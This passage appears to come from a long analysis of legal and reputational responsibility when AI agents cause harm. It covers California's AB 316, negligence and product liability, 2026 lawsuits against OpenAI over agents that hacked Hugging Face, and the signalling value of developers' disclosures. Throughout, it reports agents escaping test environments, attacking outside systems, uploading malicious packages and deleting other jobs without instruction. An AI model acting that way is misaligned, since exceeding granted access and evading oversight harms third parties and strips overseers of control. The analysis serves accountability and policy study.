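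The operational failure still matters under the revised account, because the harm required the open connection whether the models made an honest mistake or explained away the evidence. A better prompt and a closed network might have prevented these attacks, but if the bias is real, the models could ignore similar warnings even where nothing is misconfigured.

### Separate ratings for actor and cause

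Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents, including those at Hugging Face, in Anthropic's exercises and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. They separately assess the evidence that an agent acted and the evidence about why it did, as with the Anthropic employee's agents that deleted other jobs. This prevents the common mistake of trusting an explanation too much because the act itself was logged in detail.

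They also distinguish how strongly the evidence supports an explanation. At the weakest level, an incident merely fits the pattern a theory describes. At the next, the theory explains the sequence of events at least as well as its rivals. They claim support for a cause only where some evidence favours it over the rivals. In all three groups of incidents, for instance, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and took another. This matches a sociological theory of why people break rules, but the match alone doesn't show that the blocked route caused the act.

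The sample limits what Lemieux and Abouzeid can conclude about causes. It contains only disclosed incidents in which an agent broke a rule, so it omits agents that met the same obstacle and stopped. Suppose that 1,000 agents find their permitted route blocked. The published incidents might look much the same whether 10 of them went on to break a rule or 500 did, although a blocked route would be far more dangerous in the second case. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs, and describe their work as a test of whether the theories are plausible. Researchers would also need records of uneventful runs to estimate how often a blocked route leads to harm, and developers hold most of those records.

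## Legal responsibility when a developer disowns an act

A court can decide who pays for the damage before anyone fully understands why an agent acted. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the relevant facts are probably true, and which facts are relevant depends on the legal basis of the claim. A developer may therefore have to pay even if it truthfully disowns the act.

Take an invented case in California. An agent running on a developer's model uploads a malicious package to a public software library. A freight company installs the package, which deletes its booking records. The freight company spends $1.4 million on restoring its systems and loses $600,000 in business, so the damage comes to $2 million. Its main claims would be these:

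| Explanation | Whom it can sue besides the developer | Main claim against the developer | What it must prove | The developer's main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ordered or tolerated the attack | The managers involved | Deliberate damage | Someone with authority ordered the attack, or knew of it and let it continue | Nobody with authority ordered it or knew of it |
| An insider acted without permission | The employee, or the contractor and the contractor's employer | An employer's liability for its staff, or careless supervision | The act was connected with the job, or the developer ignored warning signs | The act was purely private, or an independent contractor did it |
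| An outsider used the model | The thief or customer | Careless security | Reasonable security would probably have prevented the damage | The developer took reasonable care, or the crime broke the chain of causation |
| The agent acted without direction | The operator, or a tester that set up the run | Careless testing or deployment, or a defective product | Reasonable care would have prevented a foreseeable kind of harm, or the product was defective | The developer took reasonable care, nobody could have foreseen the harm, or someone else was at fault |

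The freight company may not know which row describes its case, but it can plead several of them as alternatives. Once a suit is under way, American courts let each side demand documents from the other and question its staff. A claimant who knows little more than the developer's name can get the developer's internal records this way, unless the court dismisses the case first.

### Orders, employees and contractors

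The freight company doesn't need a written order to prove that a manager ordered the attack. Claimants often prove intent from a defendant's conduct, the context and what the defendant presumably knew, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The rank of the person responsible can affect the damages. California courts can add punitive damages for malicious conduct, but a corporation generally pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the conduct, approved it, or knowingly kept a dangerous employee.

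Showing that a junior engineer acted alone therefore helps a developer, but the developer may still owe the $2 million. An employer is liable for harm its employees cause within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. The usual justification is that a business should bear the risks that ordinarily come with its work.

An act can break a company rule and still fall within the scope of employment. Suppose an engineer's job is to test whether agents can plant malicious packages, and the engineer skips a required review and lets the agent use the real library instead of a copy. The engineer was doing the developer's work badly, so the developer would probably be liable. If the engineer instead used the agent to ruin the freight company because it had fired a relative, a court would more likely treat the attack as a private act. xAI called the change to Grok's instructions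 "unauthorized", which describes a breach of company policy but doesn't settle whether the change was within the scope of employment.

If the act was private, the freight company can still claim that the developer supervised the engineer carelessly. The freight company would have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, that this engineer posed a risk of this kind. An earlier attempt by the engineer to misuse an agent would be good evidence of that, unlike a record of arriving late.

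A client usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, because the contractor decides how to do the work. Courts look at who actually had control, whatever the contract calls the relationship. The client can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or instructing the contractor, and for some especially dangerous kinds of work. A court might treat testing an unfiltered hacking agent as such work, but that would be a new application of the rule.

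A developer in the position of Irregular's customers couldn't rely on the contractor rule alone. It had chosen to supply a model without the usual filters, and a claimant can sue over that choice no matter who controlled the network.

### When a thief or a customer used the model

If a thief made the package with a stolen model, the freight company can sue the thief, but the thief is probably hard to find and may have no money. The company's claim against the developer would be for negligence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the standard elements: the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach was closely enough connected to the injury to count as its legal cause.

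Each element would be difficult to prove. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from criminals unless their own conduct has increased the danger, so the freight company would argue that the developer built a dangerous tool and stored it carelessly. It would then have to show that reasonable security would have stopped this thief. That is easier if the developer left the weights on an unprotected server than if a foreign intelligence service spent a year breaking in.

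The loss must also have depended on the theft. If the thief could have written the same package just as easily with a free model, the freight company might have suffered the same loss anyway. This defence works better for a simple package than for an attack that required the stolen model.

Even a developer with careless security may not be liable, because a deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation. Courts usually reject this defence when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the reception desk, for example, can't easily put all the blame on a burglar who uses them. A developer's published warnings about the theft of model weights would help to show that it could foresee the crime, but not that its precautions were unreasonable. To use the defence, the developer would first need evidence of a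 theft.

A dispute about cars offers a partial comparison. In December 2025, the California Attorney General announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia over cars that were easy to steal. The manufacturers agreed to install a free security update and to compensate eligible owners whose cars thieves had damaged. The state's complaint, *People v. Hyundai*, relied on California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. The manufacturers evidently had to deal with the state's claim even though thieves had committed the crimes. However, a settlement is not a ruling on the law, and the payments went to the manufacturers' own customers, whereas the freight company is more like a pedestrian hit by a stolen car.

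The position is similar if one of the developer's ordinary customers told the agent to make the package. The developer's terms of use may forbid this, but they don't bind the freight company. Its best evidence would be signs of abuse that the developer saw and ignored, such as earlier attempts from the same account.

#### How the parties would share the $2 million

Suppose a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the thief and 30 percent on the developer. The developer's share of the $2 million loss would be $600,000. But in California, defendants who together caused a financial loss are generally each liable for all of it, so the freight company could collect the full $2 million from the developer. The developer could then try to recover $1.4 million from the thief. So blaming someone else may save a developer very little if they can't pay.

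The claimant's own fault reduces the award. If the freight company was 20 percent at fault because it installed an unknown package without checking it, it could recover at most $1.6 million.

Another obstacle is that courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other, whether or not AI is involved. The freight company would argue that deleting its records damaged its property and that this damage caused its lost business. If the court disagreed, the claim could fail even if everyone accepted that the developer had been careless.

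### When nobody asked for the attack

The freight company can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. The rule about employees doesn't directly apply, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether owners of a "rogue AI" would still use it to argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties. The comparison might not help them, because an agent that plants a malicious package to complete its assigned task is more like the engineer who does the developer's work by a forbidden method than the one with a private grudge.

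The main claim would again be negligence, this time in how the developer tested or deployed the agent. The freight company could point to choices such as switching off filters, leaving a network connection open and not monitoring the run. It would have to show that better choices would probably have prevented the damage.

The freight company must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts normally ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The company would need evidence that a careful developer would have expected its agent to attack outside systems, but not that anyone should have predicted this package. Whether such an attack was foreseeable depends heavily on when the test took place. After the incidents at Hugging Face and in Irregular's exercises became public in the summer of 2026, a developer running a similar test could hardly claim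 that it was not.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, removes one possible defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

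The law doesn't prevent a defendant from presenting other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, or from presenting evidence that somebody else was at fault. In the freight company's case, it would treat a developer's arguments roughly as follows:

- "Our agent decided by itself to upload the package, so we are not liable." The law bars this argument.
- "A failed disk deleted the records, and the package never ran." The developer may argue this, because it concerns causation.
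- "No careful developer could have expected an agent to attack a software library." The developer may argue this, because it concerns foreseeability.
- "Our testing partner left the connection open." The developer may argue this, because it concerns somebody else's fault.

The first and third arguments can be hard to separate, because a developer might say that it could not foresee the act because the agent chose its own methods. According to an earlier legislative analysis quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill was meant to foreclose the argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court could reconcile the two by letting the developer argue about what it could have known and what precautions were reasonable, while stopping it from treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer.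 No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

The wording probably resulted from opposition to the bill. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written in June, records a joint objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The enacted law names the same three subjects. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

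#### Arguments for and against the law

Supporters argued that whoever profits from an AI system should answer for the harm it does. The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that an AI system has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could blame only the system would get nothing, and developers would have less reason to be careful. It compared the developer to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. It also expected fewer motions and appeals and earlier settlements, because companies could no longer spend years litigating whether the AI was to blame.

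Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, objected that the legislature was restricting what defendants could argue before it had settled when claimants could sue. It predicted a flood of lawsuits and less investment. TechNet had argued earlier that the bill could impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful.

The objection that the law creates strict liability is weak against the final text. A claimant must still prove every element of the claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed, and a developer can still show that it tested its agent properly. The law firm Baker Botts also concludes that the law does not create strict liability in its guide for companies, *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. It advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, which they may need to prove that they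 took care.

It is less clear how much the law changes. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the law bars, and the Assembly committee doubted that the defence would have succeeded anyway. The law may matter most for companies that use somebody else's model. Baker Botts notes that such a company can't blame the agent's autonomy, even if the company knew little about how the model worked. The company can ask the developer to agree by contract to cover losses the agent causes, but that agreement doesn't affect the victim's right to sue.

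#### The Air Canada chatbot

The committees' main example of the barred defence was a Canadian case against Air Canada. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

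The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this view because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. "Separate legal entity" has become famous as Air Canada's defence, but the words "in effect" suggest that the tribunal was summarising the airline's argument.

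The ruling is a useful early example of a company failing to disown its AI system, but it doesn't settle the harder cases. The chatbot gave a wrong answer about fares while doing its assigned job of answering customers, and Air Canada could easily have foreseen that such an error would cost a customer money. The tribunal did not have to consider an agent that attacked a stranger while doing a task that didn't require an attack.

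### Product liability in California and the EU

If an agent that the developer sold caused the freight company's loss, the freight company could also claim that the product was defective. Under strict product liability, it would have to show that a defective design or the lack of an adequate warning caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

It is uncertain whether an AI model counts as a product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left that question to the courts, where claimants are now raising it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, combines strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn with negligence claims on the same two grounds. The negligence claims can continue if the judge decides that the system is not a product. Florida has also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT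 users, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it unusual to treat the chatbot as a defective product.

These cases concern a service that the public uses. Product liability is harder to apply to an unreleased model in an internal test, because it covers businesses that put products on the market. That would be a problem for a claim over the Hugging Face intrusion, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

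The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) settles part of the question by expressly counting software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so it doesn't apply to the incidents of that summer.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive also keeps a manufacturer's liability the same even if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw, contributed to the damage.

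Even if the freight company were in Europe, it couldn't claim under the directive, which allows claims only by individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on national negligence law or its contracts. A family whose photographs the package had deleted might have a claim under the directive.

### Computer crime and intent

Laws against hacking are mostly written for deliberate acts. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It also covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

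A manager who ordered the attack on the freight company, an insider who told the agent to do it, or a thief who carried it out would fit this definition. The definition is much harder to apply to a researcher who gave an agent a harmless task. The researcher intended to start the run but not to break into anything, and may have been asleep when the agent uploaded the package.

One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that it had no authorisation for the servers, which would be damaging evidence if an employee had written it. But an agent's reasoning doesn't establish what its developer knew or intended, because courts attribute knowledge to a company through its people and, as Live Science notes, AI systems are not legal persons. Prosecutors would have to look for a human who knew enough. A manager who reads an alert about a break-in and lets the run continue is in a worse legal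 position from then on, though knowing about a risk may still fall short of the intent that a statute requires.

AB 316 doesn't solve this problem either. It removes a defense in civil suits, but plaintiffs must still prove knowledge or intent where the claim requires it, as fraud does. The Assembly committee asked how such claims could work when an AI system causes the harm.

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, emphasises intentional misconduct over liability based on impact, according to Baker Botts. It forbids developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The act would presumably not cover an undirected attack on a freight company in Texas, although the company could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. This approach protects developers from punishment for harm they did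 not expect, but it gives them an incentive to know as little as possible about what their agents might do.

### Legal action over the 2026 incidents

On August 3, 2026, fifteen states led by Iowa demanded an account of the Hugging Face intrusion from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, they criticised the company for running the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking and for not confirming that the environment was isolated. Both criticisms concern OpenAI's own choices, so they would be relevant even if nobody at the company wanted the attack.

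The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on September 30. The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the agency could close it without bringing a case.

#### The suit by a safety group

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a suit in San Francisco that appears to be the first over the intrusion. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

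This is also the first reported use of AB 316 in connection with the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

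AB 316 may stop OpenAI from giving that reply, but LASST still has to deal with the word "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The public evidence of what OpenAI knew mostly concerns the misuse of its own package server. LASST also alleges that OpenAI switched off its filters and then supervised the agents poorly (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). If true, this would be good evidence that OpenAI was careless, which is different from acting knowingly.

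Another difficulty is that LASST, as far as it knows, was not hacked. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) explains that the group therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. The group says it was harmed because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that a medical association might sue on a similar basis, so the argument isn't hopeless. OpenAI can reply that informing the public about AI incidents is such a group's normal work.

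Hugging Face would have had a more direct claim, but it had indicated it would not sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that this and Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face persuaded him that someone else should sue.

#### The suits by Florida and California

Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the request cites the intrusions at Hugging Face, the software library RubyGems and an Australian government website. The request also includes protections for children who use ChatGPT, so the agents' attacks are only part of the case.

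California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He had subpoenaed the company about six weeks earlier as part of an investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance (a harm to a community or a considerable number of people).

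According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This responds to the main argument AB 316 leaves open to developers, that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped before the attack. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The alleged missed signs are the better evidence, since a general warning about a technology doesn't show that a company should have expected a particular test to fail.

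The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. The difference could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but much depends on how serious the undisclosed incidents were, since a loss of control does not necessarily mean a successful attack. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, the company allegedly detected an agent's escape within minutes, yet the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. Such a delay would be harder to excuse in September than in July.

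OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). This reply might help to show that the problem is technically hard, but it is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI could foresee the attack, because a risk every developer knows about is foreseeable.

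The nuisance claim may be hard for the state to win, because a break-in at one company looks less like a harm to the community than a polluted river does. Bonta therefore stresses the wider risk to critical infrastructure and the public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could instead count misleading statements, for example, but orders that change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

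As of mid-November 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The suits by LASST and California are unlikely to test AB 316 in the kind of case it was written for, a victim's claim for compensation. LASST is asking for an order against future intrusions, and private claimants can't get ordinary damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Does autonomy leave a responsibility gap?

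In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can control and predict. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker may have neither the control nor the knowledge that would make blame fair. Blaming the machine itself makes no sense.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported AB 316 but took this worry seriously. It expected AI systems to cause some harms that their owners did not want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice. Negligence requires a human who should have acted differently, and in such cases there may not be one.

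The usual reply is that people made the important choices before the agent acted. Degioanni argued in Live Science that people give an agent its goals, means and guardrails. On this view, a developer that can't predict an agent's next step can still decide not to give it an open internet connection. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, said in the same article that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility simply by saying the AI acted on its own.

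The reply fits the best-documented incidents well, since developers and testers had switched off filters, left connections open or failed to watch the runs. A developer can see that a hacking agent should run on a closed network without predicting exactly what it will do. Unpredictability can even count against developers, since they have more reason to limit an agent's access if they know it may do almost anything.

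The reply is weaker when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose it tested the agent thoroughly, gave it only the access it needed and monitored it live, but the agent found a route that no expert had considered and uploaded the package within seconds. Because the developer chose the task, the access and the safeguards well, a court could find that it was not negligent, and AB 316 would not prevent that finding.

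There may be nobody to blame in such a case, but someone still has to bear the loss. Under negligence law, the freight company would bear the $2 million itself. The law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities, and legislatures or courts could extend it to highly autonomous agents. Developers would then pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. Supporters would consider this fair because developers profit from the agents, while opponents would object that it gives developers a reason to build less.

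## What a developer's explanation tells others

Unlike a court, customers, rival laboratories and foreign governments usually can't make a developer hand over its records. They may have only days to decide whether to believe a developer that says "our agent acted alone" or "an employee did it". Either statement may be true, but a developer that had ordered the act would have good reason to say the same.

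Suppose outsiders initially put the chance that an act was undirected at 80 percent. Out of 100 developers in this position, 80 would be innocent and 20 would have ordered or tolerated the act. If all 100 claim that an agent acted alone, the claim doesn't help outsiders tell the two groups apart, so the chance stays at 80 percent.

Talk can still be informative when it exposes the speaker to a risk. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even "cheap talk" between adversaries can change what they believe about each other's intentions. States that feel threatened may build arms, find new allies or strike first, so a state has reason to be careful about what it says to them. Similarly, when OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it exposed itself to lawsuits, which made that part of its statement easy to believe. Its claim that nobody had told the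 agents to do it was much less risky, since a lie would have hurt OpenAI only if somebody later found the order.

Detailed claims are riskier for a liar than vague ones. If a developer publishes the agent's task, the time the run began and the names of the staff who started it, anyone inside the company who knows these details are false can contradict them. xAI's statement about Grok in May 2025 named nobody and included no change record, so it gave people very little to contradict.

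### Opening the logs

Suppose innocent developers open their logs to outsiders 90 percent of the time and guilty ones 25 percent. Then 72 of the 80 innocent developers and 5 of the 20 guilty ones open their logs. About 94 percent of the developers that open their logs are therefore innocent (72 of 77), compared with about 35 percent of those that refuse (8 of 23).

These percentages are invented for illustration. The result depends on how far apart the two rates are:

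| Innocent developers that open their logs | Guilty developers that open their logs | Chance the act was undirected, if the developer opens them | Chance the act was undirected, if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 94% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 89% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, innocent developers often have other reasons to refuse to open their logs, so a refusal is only mild evidence of guilt. In the bottom row, guilty developers can edit the logs or choose which ones to show, so opening them proves nothing. The calculation covers only the developer's willingness to open its logs, not what outsiders then find in them, which may matter much more.

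A developer may have innocent reasons for refusing to share records. Transcripts can reveal its training methods to competitors, and they can contain other people's data. *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) quotes a September 2026 statement in which OpenAI said that, in 53 cases, agents in its research environment had posted images uploaded by users. Lawyers may advise a company to publish nothing while it faces lawsuits, because claimants can quote whatever it publishes. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders usually loses the right to keep that advice confidential. This is a good reason to withhold a legal memo but a poor one to withhold ordinary logs, because giving a lawyer a copy doesn't turn them into legal advice.

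A developer can address most of these concerns by letting a reviewer read the logs in confidence. Refusing to publish the logs is therefore weak evidence of guilt, while refusing to let anyone inspect them is much stronger evidence.

### Which signals are costly?

A costly signal is informative because sending it would burden a developer with something to hide more than an innocent one. If an act burdens both equally, both may be equally willing to do it, and it wouldn't help others tell them apart.

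Disclosing an incident early may benefit a developer as well as hurt it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones, and that the company needed to raise money. This is a fair objection to treating any disclosure as a sacrifice, although the lawsuits that followed were a real cost.

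A disclosure is more informative if the developer could have kept quiet. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed its models' break-ins, so Anthropic might well have been able to keep them secret. A developer that had ordered those break-ins would be very unlikely to announce them. OpenAI had less choice on July 21, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and held matching records. OpenAI also reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks before outsiders exposed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on September 25 that the company had not published its findings "as fast as we would have liked". The delay could be due to the size of the review or to reluctance to publish.

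Inviting outside investigators is risky for a guilty developer only if the investigators are free to find what it wants to hide. OpenAI, for example, set the period that METR and Redwood could examine. A guilty developer might accept such an investigation if the evidence that it ordered the incident lay outside that period. It would run a greater risk if the investigators chose the dates and the people to interview.

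Outside auditors may soon be too common for having one to distinguish a developer from its competitors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. The auditors' findings could still distinguish these companies if enough of the findings are published.

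Halting training for a month is expensive, but about equally so for an innocent developer and a guilty one. A halt therefore shows that the developer takes the problem seriously, or wants people to think so, but it is little evidence of whether anyone ordered the act. An exception would be an intrusion that the developer ordered to benefit a particular project, for example by stealing a rival's data, because cancelling that project would mean giving up what the developer had gained.

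Paying for damage has a similar weakness. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay a victim $2 million, and a guilty one might gladly do so to keep its records out of court, especially if the victim agreed to stay silent. A public promise to compensate every victim an independent assessor finds would be more informative, because a developer that knows of a dozen undiscovered break-ins would expect to pay far more than a developer that knows of one.

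### The dispute over "rogue"

The word "rogue" became common in reports about the Hugging Face intrusion. KTVU's headline was *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, although none of the OpenAI statements quoted in the article contains the word. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the same article that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable similarly argued in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that the word presents poor engineering as an unpredictable act of rebellion and draws attention away from permissions and network controls.

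Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Later evidence supports him on this point. Cools had said that the system followed specific instructions in its prompt, but the prompt contained no order to attack Hugging Face.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Montel says that an agent usually does what its developer optimised it to do, but through a shortcut the developer didn't anticipate. Most people who call an act undirected mean something very similar. Shea-Blymyer's statement is about how the act happened, while Cools and Montel worry mainly about who will answer for it. Both can be right, because people can set up a test carelessly and the agent can then choose a target that nobody suggested.

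Higgins goes further than the other critics, arguing that "rogue" implies a decision to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI's agents do not appear to have been told not to hack when they broke into government databases. He suspects that the company wanted to see whether they would. Criticizing OpenAI for the missing prohibition is fair, but its absence is weak evidence of a deliberate test, because developers who hadn't thought of the problem would also have left it out.

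Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, accuses companies of "responsibility laundering". She told The Indian Express that they call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular, and a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. Outsiders could test this by collecting a company's statements about many incidents. If the description depends on the publicity rather than the evidence in the logs, outsiders can't learn what happened from it. Molnar offers no such evidence, so her claim is plausible but untested.

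Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, accept that agents act in ways nobody intended but still want companies to be responsible for the harm, including harm from internal tests. The Indian Express reports that the two have revised some of their earlier views because companies' basic controls were weaker than they had expected. Their position seems the most sensible. Plainer wording would also help, such as "The agent attacked without instructions, in a test from which staff had removed the usual filters," which includes both what the agent did undirected and what people chose to do.

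### Why doubt weakens precaution

A developer that can plausibly deny responsibility for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and cuts the chance of $10 million in harm to other people from 30 percent to 10 percent. The measure is worth its cost because it reduces expected harm by $2 million, from $3 million to $1 million.

The developer weighs the measure's cost only against the compensation it would avoid paying. If victims can trace the harm to the developer 40 percent of the time, the measure saves it $0.8 million, so the developer won't spend the $1 million. It would buy the measure only if victims could trace the harm at least 50 percent of the time.

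Tracing harm to a developer isn't always enough to make it take precautions. If victims trace 80 percent of incidents but the developer successfully disowns 40 percent of those, it pays in only 48 percent of cases and still declines to take them. A law such as California's AB 316, which removes one way of disowning an AI agent's act, can therefore encourage precautions without making any incident easier to trace.

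Doubt can also discourage a developer from keeping good records. Without the safety measure, the developer in this example expects to pay $1.2 million (40 percent of $3 million). If better logs raised the chance of tracing to 80 percent, the developer would buy the measure for $1 million and expect to pay another $0.8 million in compensation. Even free logs would therefore raise its total cost from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. Real developers also care about their reputation and their own systems, and OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's systems too, so the incentive to stay ignorant may be weaker in practice.

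Courts could compensate for untraced cases by awarding more than the harm done. If victims trace 40 percent of incidents, awards of 2.5 times the harm would make the developer pay the full expected cost. But a company wrongly held responsible would also pay 2.5 times the harm.

Another solution is to check developers' precautions before anything goes wrong, when there is nothing to trace. Montel suggests that insurers could refuse to cover companies whose agents lack firm limits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor propose liability for companies that ignore basic safety rules. Both proposals require someone to inspect the developer's controls. This is easier than tracing an agent through other people's servers, but the developer has to cooperate.

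### Deterrence when nobody is sure who attacked

Governments have dealt with uncertainty about attackers for much longer. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several potential attackers. An attacker with an opportunity strikes if its gain exceeds the added risk of retaliation. The defender sees only an imperfect signal, such as a server's location or the style of some code, and uses it to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty.

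In the model, retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender a benefit of *y*. Retaliating against an innocent party gives it *y* − 1, which is always a loss. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *p*, its expected payoff from retaliating is *y* − (1 − *p*), so it retaliates when *p* is at least 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be at least 75 percent sure.

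The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or raise a false alarm. The Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm in 2018, when it reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database that turned out to be a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch.

The attackers also affect one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more. Something similar could happen with careless developers. Investigators already know of many incidents involving OpenAI's agents and may suspect OpenAI first when they find unexplained activity, which would reduce the pressure on its competitors to be careful.

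#### How better detection can backfire

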